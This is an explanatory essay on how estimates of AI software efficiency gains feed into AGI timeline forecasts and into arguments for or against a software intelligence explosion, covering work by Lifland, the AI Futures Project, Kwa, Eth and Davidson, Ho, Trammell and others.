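In May 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the AI 2027 forecasters, gathered the available evidence on efficiency to update the forecast. He described his notes as rough.

| Evidence | Efficiency gain a year |
|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' 2024 fit to text-prediction loss | 2.5× to 2.8× |
| DeepSeek-V3 compared with GPT-4 | Over 2.8× |
| Alibaba's Qwen models, general knowledge and science tests | 3× to 10× |
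| Alibaba's Qwen models, mathematics and coding | Over 10× |
| Successive Qwen models at equal training compute | 1× to 10×, best guess 4× |
| Post-training improvements from 2020 to 2024, combined | About 10×, with serious limitations |

Another of Lifland's comparisons seems to contain an error. DeepMind's Chinchilla scored 67.6% on the MMLU exam in March 2022 with 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, and Qwen-14B scored 66.3% in September 2023 with 2.5 × 10²³. Lifland gives the gain as about 2.8× a year, but these figures imply only 1.7×.

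Lifland also showed why price data can't simply stand in for training efficiency. Epoch AI had found that the price of a given level of performance fell about 40× a year. If price is proportional to a model's size, and developers increase training text in line with size, then training compute is proportional to the square of the price. The training compute needed for that performance would therefore have fallen 40 × 40, or 1,600×, a year. Lifland rejected this figure as obviously too large, and attributed most of the price fall to distillation, to training small models on unusually large amounts of text, and to tuning for benchmarks.

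Lifland settled on about 4× a year, giving most weight to general tests and a little to mathematics and coding. He then raised the estimate to 6.3× to allow for improvements that grow with scale, such as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM. This adjustment adds a third to the yearly orders of magnitude, though he was highly uncertain about its size. With compute growing 4.5× a year, the adjustment raises the growth of effective compute from 18× to 28× a year.

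The adjustment is hard to apply to future years. Lifland expected compute growth to fall from 4.5× to 1.55× a year between 2028 and 2031. If improvements yield more only because compute grows, their contribution should shrink over the same years. A forecaster who kept using 6.3× would be assuming that this part of the gain continues even as compute growth slows.

### The December 2025 model

The AI Futures Project described a new model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Its main early milestone is an "automated coder", an AI that can replace all the coders at a leading AI company. The model works as a loop:

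1. Training compute times software efficiency gives effective compute, which determines how many coding tasks AI can do.
2. Human coders, AI coders and compute for experiments together determine how much experimental work the company gets done. Extra coders help less and less. By default, four times as many count as only about twice as much.
3. The model multiplies this by "research taste", the skill of choosing and learning from experiments, to get total research effort.
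4. Research effort improves software efficiency, which raises effective compute and starts the loop again.

For the fourth step, the model uses an equation from the economics of innovation:

growth rate of efficiency = research effort / efficiency^β

where β measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, efficiency can keep tripling every year only if research effort also triples every year. If β is 0.5, research effort has to grow only 1.7× a year.

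Cotra took her requirement from biology, but the AI Futures model sets it by extending METR's time-horizon trend. This changes what the efficiency estimate does. Suppose time horizons have doubled every six months while compute has grown 5× a year, and compute growth then falls to 2×:

| Assumed efficiency growth a year | Effective compute needed per doubling | Doubling time after compute slows |
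|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.9× | 9.1 months |
| 10× | 7.1× | 7.8 months |

If compute keeps growing 5× a year, the forecast date is the same in both rows, because a higher efficiency rate makes effective compute grow faster but also means that each past doubling of the time horizon must have needed more of it. The estimate affects the date only if the old trend changes, for example if compute growth slows or research speeds up. In a model like Cotra's, by contrast, a higher rate always makes the date earlier.

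Most of the change from AI 2027 therefore came from other assumptions. With Lifland's median inputs, the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Updated inputs, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Less acceleration from AI research tools | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Counting compute for experiments as an input to research | 1 year |

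The old model assumed that efficiency gains would not get harder to find, though its authors say they had not realised this. It also treated research as needing only labour, so their correction moves the model closer to the view that compute drives efficiency.

Both forecasters set their own medians later than the model's. Lifland moved his from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly because the model assumes data improves in step with algorithms, and he thinks a shortage of good data could slow progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his median for the automated coder from 2029 to 2030.

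The model is far more sensitive to how METR's trend continues. By default, each doubling of the time horizon comes more easily than the last. Kokotajlo found that a plain exponential trend would delay the automated coder by five years, to 2034. But if the horizon doubles about every four months, as it has in recent models, even a plain exponential would reach it in 2030. He worried that METR would give up measuring horizons by 2027, leaving forecasters unable to tell which trend was right. METR's tests were already becoming unreliable for the best models in 2026.

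### Eight inputs instead of 33

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, thought the December model was too sensitive to time horizons. One of its 33 inputs, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon becomes, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he reduced the model to eight inputs and left time horizons out.

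Kwa has software efficiency growing 5× a year in January 2026 and compute growing 2.6× a year until 2029, then more slowly. As effective compute rises, so does the share of AI research tasks that AI can do:

share automated = σ(v × (log(effective compute) − log(E)))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly that share rises. Kwa thinks going from 50% to 73% would take 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute. By the same formula, reaching 99% from 50% would take about 1,000 to 240 million times as much. In the middle of Kwa's range for 1/v, it would take about 500,000 times as much, close to the million-fold gap in the opening example.

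At Kwa's starting rates, effective compute grows 13× a year and would close that middle gap in 5.1 years. If efficiency grew 3× a year, closing the gap would take 6.4 years, and if it grew 10× a year, 4.0 years. These figures leave out the later slowdown in compute growth and the speed-up from automated research. Kwa's simulations include both, and their median date for 99% automation is 2032.

Kwa calls the measurement of algorithmic progress one of the two main uncertainties in timelines but gives it a single value, 5×, while most other inputs get a range. In his sensitivity test, the dates depend mainly on β and v, but the test doesn't show how the dates would change if the 5× were wrong. He also assumes that training and inference efficiency improve at the same rate, which the price data don't establish.

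He argues that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. He lists slower growth in compute and staff around 2030 as the first reason it might stall, but he thinks researchers would also have to run out of new methods.

### If compute growth slows

Compute growth may slow because larger investments take longer to complete. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a company can rent $30 million worth of chips almost immediately, but needs one to two years to build a $3 billion data centre. Investments of $10 billion to $30 billion take two to three years. At around $300 billion, the company may need an entirely new chip factory, which takes four to five years to build.

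Whitfill and colleagues estimated what such a slowdown would do to time horizons. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve only as fast as compute for experiments allows. In the long run, this gives

growth of algorithms = (λ/β) × growth of experimental compute

where λ measures how much extra experiments help and β measures how much harder improvements become to find. If compute for training and experiments grow together, halving their growth also halves the growth of algorithms. Time horizons then grow at half the old rate too. This is the proportional case from the opening example.

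The argument also depends on time horizons responding to compute in the same way at every scale. To test this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the groups, or 95% after they adjusted for how well each model's size matched its amount of training text. The fit flattened slightly for the largest models, and they don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

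The same slope gives an estimate of efficiency gains. A tenfold increase in training compute multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8. At that rate, METR's original trend of a doubling every seven months, or 3.3× a year, would require effective compute to grow about 14× a year. If training compute grew 3.9× a year, better methods contributed the remaining factor of 3.5. This is the published estimate, with a 95% interval of about 2× to 37× a year. Unlike the 2024 estimate from text-prediction loss, it includes post-training and uses a measure of useful work. But the interval is too wide to distinguish the usual 3× from Ho's 10×.

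The forecast of future compute is based on OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, as reported in the press. In this forecast, compute keeps growing at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

| Time horizon | Success rate | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 50% | 2 years |
| 1 month | 50% | 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
| 1 month | 80% | 7 years |

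Harder milestones are delayed more because AI still has more progress to make toward them when the slowdown begins. If larger models also get less benefit from extra compute, as the flattening suggests, the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% rises from two years to seven.

These delays depend on how fast time horizons and compute grew together in the past, not on the 3.5× estimate. The crucial assumption is that only compute limits algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues tried another version in which progress also depends on researchers. In that version, if compute growth halved while OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6× a year, time-horizon growth would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. A much larger supply of automated researchers might soften the slowdown more, but the main model excludes that possibility.

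Faster recent progress could also shorten the delays, which are based on the seven-month doubling time for 2019 to 2025. If horizons keep doubling every four months until 2028, AI will reach more of the milestones before compute growth slows.

### Surveys and prediction markets

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho argues that nobody can have a well-informed view of when AGI will arrive without understanding software progress. The best-known survey and market questions ask for a date or a probability, and the answers don't reveal what rate of efficiency people had in mind. The AI Futures Project lists several such forecasts alongside models and simple extrapolations:

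| Forecast | Median or central date | Role of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 survey of AI researchers: machines do every task better than people | 2047 | Not part of the question |
| The same survey: machines can do every human job | 2116 | Not part of the question |
| Combined Metaculus and Manifold forecasts of AGI, late 2025 | 2030 | Not part of the question |
| AI company revenue extended to $100 trillion a year | End of 2031 | None |
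| GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy | 2034 | Explicit input |

The two survey answers differ by 69 years, far more than any plausible efficiency rate would change the result in the opening example. Both questions describe machines that can do everything people do, so most of the gap probably comes from the wording. Respondents also gave quite different answers when asked for the probability of AGI by a given year instead of the year by which AGI would have a given probability.

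The revenue forecast gives a date in the early 2030s without using an efficiency estimate. It starts from about $20 billion a year and assumes that revenue grows 4.1× a year until it is comparable to the whole world economy. Older forecasts often left out efficiency too. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg compared computer speed with the brain and predicted AGI in the late 2020s. But Hans Moravec used the same approach in 1988 to predict 2010, then changed his forecast to 2040 in 1999.

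A median date is therefore poor evidence of how fast a forecaster expects efficiency to improve. Two people may both answer 2035 even though one expects gains of 3× a year and a small remaining gap, while the other expects 10× a year and a much larger gap.

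## Whether efficiency gains could feed on themselves without more compute

In the AI Futures Project's model, AI systems speed up research while compute also grows. Some forecasters make the stronger claim that automated software research could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gives the most detailed case for this claim.

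The forecasters start from the point when AI systems can do all the work of AI research. The systems' discoveries make AI more efficient, so the same chips can run more of these systems, which make further discoveries. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more work. Progress accelerates only if the number of systems doing research grows faster than the work needed for each new improvement.

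### The returns to software research

Forecasters compare the two effects using a number, r, which measures the returns to software research. Each time the total research effort to date doubles, software efficiency doubles r times. If r is 2, doubling the total effort makes software four times as efficient.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with AI researchers who each write one paper a month. At first, the chips can run only one researcher. It takes two papers to double efficiency, and the same chips can then run two researchers.

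| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers | Papers needed, hard case | Months | Papers needed, easy case | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

The number of researchers doubles with each row. In the hard case, the number of papers needed triples, so r is about 0.6 and progress slows down. In the easy case, the number of papers needed rises by only half, so r is about 1.7 and progress speeds up. Progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. If the easy case continued forever, efficiency would become infinite after eight months. Eth and Davidson don't expect that, because a fixed set of chips must have some physical limit, and r would fall as software approached it.

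In this simple model, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling after full automation took a month, the next four would take:

| r | Length of the next four doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 41, 55, 74 and 100 days |
| 1 | 30 days each |
| 3 | 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days |

Even with r at 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year. Eth and Davidson guess that AI now improves by roughly that much in a year, with hardware and spending included. So progress could stay fast for a while even as it slowed, at a time when AI was already very capable.

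### How the yearly rate determines r

If efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the ratio of their growth rates:

r = log(yearly growth of efficiency) / log(yearly growth of research effort)

The disputed efficiency figure therefore has a direct effect on r:

| Growth of research effort a year | r if efficiency grows 3× a year | r if it grows 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.6 | 3.3 |
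| 3× | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 5× | 0.7 | 1.4 |

Raising the efficiency estimate from 3× to 10× a year multiplies r by 2.1 in every row, because log 10 is 2.1 times log 3. This moves r from at or below the dividing line in two of the three rows to above it in all three. The growth of research effort matters as much and is also hard to measure. Counting published papers misses ideas borrowed from other fields, while counting one company's staff and chips misses research done elsewhere.

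Eth and Davidson's evidence includes Epoch AI's estimates of r for several kinds of software:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, by amount of data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

They give most weight to image recognition, where the 90% interval runs from 0.8 to 2.4. They also get a very rough value of 4 for algorithms in general by comparing a median efficiency gain of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates.

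They then adjust r upwards. Better post-training multiplies the gains from better pre-training, which might double r, and entirely new abilities might double it again. Their best guess is between 1 and 4. They also consider the usual halving time of 8 months for language models too cautious because it leaves out post-training. They settle on about 6 months, partly because the price of running a model of fixed quality had halved every 3.6 months, though some of that fall came from cheaper hardware.

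Most estimates of r for AI come from training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on inference efficiency. Eth and Davidson expect the two to improve at similar rates, and argue that companies can also use more efficient training to build smarter AI researchers instead of running more of them.

In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho agrees that 3× a year is too low and says his own guess of 10× should raise estimates of r "several-fold". By the formula above, it raises them 2.1-fold. The increase could be smaller if the 10× rate is new, because forecasters would then have to compare it with the growth of research effort in the same years, when companies were also spending far more on research. Ho is unsure how fast software improved before the recent growth in post-training.

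### If growing compute did much of the work

The formula assumes that all efficiency gains come from research effort. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many of these gains came from running a few inventions, above all the transformer, at ever larger scale. If so, earlier estimates of r attributed gains to research effort that also depended on growing compute. Ho makes this objection to essentially all existing models of a software explosion. Some include the compute used for experiments, but he knows of none that treats growth in training compute as a source of software progress.

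In Forethought's comparison, efficiency took about 13 months to double with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, instead of 7. If research effort grew at the same rate in both cases, correcting for this would reduce r by nearly half. That would almost cancel the 2.1-fold increase from Ho's higher rate, though the two adjustments come from different data and both are uncertain.

Ho considers an explosion less likely than he did before examining this evidence. He accepts that researchers could get around the limit by finding methods that yield far more from the same training run, or many small improvements that work at any scale. He thinks both are probably hard to find, since people would otherwise have found them already, but he can't rule out that researchers who are much smarter would find them. He still puts the chance of software improving by five orders of magnitude in a year at about 15%.

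Forethought argues that scale-dependence could also make rapid progress at fixed compute more likely. If many improvements work only above a certain scale, each increase in compute makes new ones possible, and automated researchers could search for them thoroughly even if compute then stopped growing. But each increase might yield less than the last, so this argument mainly adds uncertainty.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe an extreme case of dependence on scale:

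capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further doesn't increase capability. A software explosion would stop at that point until someone bought more chips.

A less restrictive interpretation is that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they knew compute would keep growing. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have looked for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories do now. We can't tell from the historical data whether good small-scale methods don't exist or researchers weren't interested in finding them.

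### What this means for limits on training runs

If efficiency gains depend on scale, a cap on training runs stays effective for longer. The proposed cap is 10²⁴ FLOP. If efficiency improved 3× a year, a run at that limit five years later would match a run of 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP using the original methods, about half the training compute of Grok 4. If efficiency doubled only every 13 months, it would match a run of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much as GPT-4 used. Even the slower rate may overstate future gains, because nearly all of the historical gain behind it came from the transformer, which developers already have.

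Forethought is more doubtful about slowing algorithmic progress while compute keeps growing. The AI 2040 proposal, for instance, would let training runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035. A scale-dependent method that saves 3× today might save 100× in those much larger runs, so delaying its discovery would make it more valuable. Forethought calls the historical record moderate evidence that such a policy would fail.

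These conclusions depend on compute remaining a bottleneck. If r stayed well above 1 on fixed hardware, a company could improve its models enormously without exceeding a compute cap. Eth and Davidson therefore want governments to monitor companies' research progress and the AI systems they use internally, as well as their chips.

### Compute for experiments

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and a software intelligence explosion would greatly increase the number of researchers without adding any chips to run experiments on. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) use the growth of the leading laboratories to estimate how much this matters. Their figures imply that the number of researchers grew about 2.3× a year, compute 3.7× and efficiency 3×. They give compute a weight of two-thirds in research progress and labour one-third.

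With these weights, total research input grows about 3.2× a year, so r is just under 1. But on fixed hardware only labour grows, which reduces r to a third of that, or about 0.3. Using Ho's estimate of 10× a year for efficiency raises it to only about 0.7. For r to pass 1, efficiency would have to improve more than 30× a year, which is near the top of Ho's interval of 2× to 50×.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a new method lets researchers train a GPT-3-sized model on a laptop, they can run far more experiments of that size on their existing chips. In the calculation above, if each doubling of efficiency also doubled the number of useful experiments, both inputs would grow and the full r of about 1 would apply again.

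Whether efficiency gains could lead to further gains without more compute depends on how large the experiments have to be. If researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed ability, each experiment will need less compute every year. If they must test ideas at close to the full size of the latest training run, they can't run more experiments even as software becomes more efficient. There is evidence for both. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs with less than a thousandth of its compute, but Alex Paino's comment about GPT-4.5 suggests that many promising ideas fail at large scale.

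Automated researchers might also get more out of each experiment by catching bugs beforehand and stopping runs as soon as the result is clear. They could concentrate on work that needs few large runs, such as improving prompts and tools. How far this could make up for a lack of additional compute is unknown. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a 2025 study tried to measure how easily labour can replace compute in AI research, but its results were inconclusive.

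Training time also limits how fast efficiency can improve, because a company can't double the efficiency of its models every five days if each new model takes three months to train. Eth and Davidson think developers could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten training, but they couldn't also use that part to make the models more capable.

### Data

Beren Millidge argues that most progress has come from better data, but estimates of r that count only AI researchers leave out the experts whom companies pay to write training data. If better data accounted for two-thirds of past progress and automated researchers could not produce more such data, only a third of the measured progress could contribute to the feedback loop.

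But automated researchers could probably produce some of it. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering pre-training text gives a gain only once, whereas developers may be able to keep expanding post-training data and automate its production. For example, AI systems could design the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning. Ho adds that the limit on training compute may matter less for this kind of progress, so better practice tasks might even be enough for an explosion.

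Tasks with checkable answers are the easiest to produce automatically. A computer can run a program or verify a proof, but it can't easily judge whether a business decision was wise. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, such as improving algorithms, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. The feedback loop requires only the narrow ones. Research on algorithms could accelerate, along with mathematics and coding, while data still limited progress in other work. A forecaster who saw rapid gains on coding benchmarks could then easily overestimate the effect on other work.

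Ho and colleagues' 2024 fit attributed most past progress to getting more out of each token, which suggests that data won't be a serious limit. However, this attribution was the least reliable part of their result.

### Dividing research among many workers

Eth and Davidson expect a company with fully automated research to have the equivalent of millions of top researchers. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) questions how much that many researchers could add. A company that doubles all its factories and workers can make at least twice as many goods, because the new factories can copy the old ones. But a second research team that makes the same discovery as the first adds almost nothing. To make twice as much progress, the teams have to divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results.

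Economists usually represent this with an exponent, λ. If λ is 1, a hundred times as many researchers make progress a hundred times as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only ten times as fast. The formula for r then becomes λ/β, where β again measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

A constant λ below 1 does not by itself prevent an explosion, because historical estimates of r already include the effect of researchers getting in each other's way. It does slow the explosion down. If r is 3 and the first doubling takes 30 days, the next two take 19 and 12 days with λ at 1, or 24 and 19 days with λ at 0.5.

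The larger risk to the explosion argument is that λ falls as the workforce grows. Research staff at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, which is weak evidence about what happens when a company adds a million workers in a few months. If the extra workers increasingly duplicated each other's work, r could fall below 1. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises Trammell as concluding that this could delay or even prevent the singularity.

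Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to coordinate better than people, since a company can copy an AI that already knows the research plan, and the copies can share their records directly. Better coordination might raise λ, but it wouldn't help with steps that have to happen in order, such as finishing one experiment before designing the next.

### How strong the feedback is now

These models describe research after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether the feedback is already strong enough for progress to accelerate with human labour and compute held constant. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and their condition for it is

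r × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of efficiency) > 1

They set r at 1 by assuming that efficiency and research effort both grow 3× a year. They set the last term at 6.5, meaning a tenfold efficiency gain adds about 15 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The condition then holds if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%.

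They estimate the actual figure at about 9%. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when such tools gave little clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Meeting the condition would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. It also describes help with human tasks, which are only part of research. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4× to 2×, which would be 2–4% per point by the same calculation. The true figure for the whole period is therefore probably below 9%.

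The threshold is much less certain, because it depends on the disputed rate of software progress, which the calculation sets at 3× a year. If software progress were 10× a year, as Ho estimates, and research effort still grew 3× a year, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, so effort may well be growing faster than 3× a year. The 6.5 is uncertain too, because it comes from published models, in which compute and methods improved together.

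An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would still be 9%, but the recent rate would be 17%. Cunningham and colleagues say the figure has been rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration a very loose first draft.

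An acceleration could also end early. The paper suggests that AI may improve some parts of training much faster than others. If half the cost of training comes from a process that AI can't improve, eliminating the other half would only double efficiency. The paper also cites a test in which AI agents tried to speed up the NanoGPT contest's training program. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while extra human work kept producing gains. The agents' results came from a single run, so this is weak evidence about AI researchers in general.

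*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a "reproduction number" for AI research, by analogy with the spread of a disease. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later models. The paper shows that a system can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible, and that ordinary research can produce rapid progress while the number is below 1. The pace of AI progress alone would therefore not reveal whether a system had passed the threshold.

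### Experiments that could narrow the disagreement

Ho and Whitfill argue that historical data can't settle the question, and that applying the usual model to a research workforce far larger than any in the past is likely to mislead. They propose one experiment to isolate the contribution of data to software progress, and another that would randomly assign different compute budgets to research teams. If teams with half the compute made nearly as much progress, compute for experiments would be a weak bottleneck. If their progress fell by half, adding AI researchers without adding chips would achieve little.

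Cunningham and colleagues would also vary the amount of labour, to show how easily labour and compute can replace each other. Using human researchers would be expensive, so they suggest using AI agents instead. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Managers may guess badly, but they know far more about their own bottlenecks than outsiders do.

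Ho also wants measurements of post-training progress and larger versions of the MIT experiments. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the training compute of models released since 2024 and how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers. They found no public data on the last of these.
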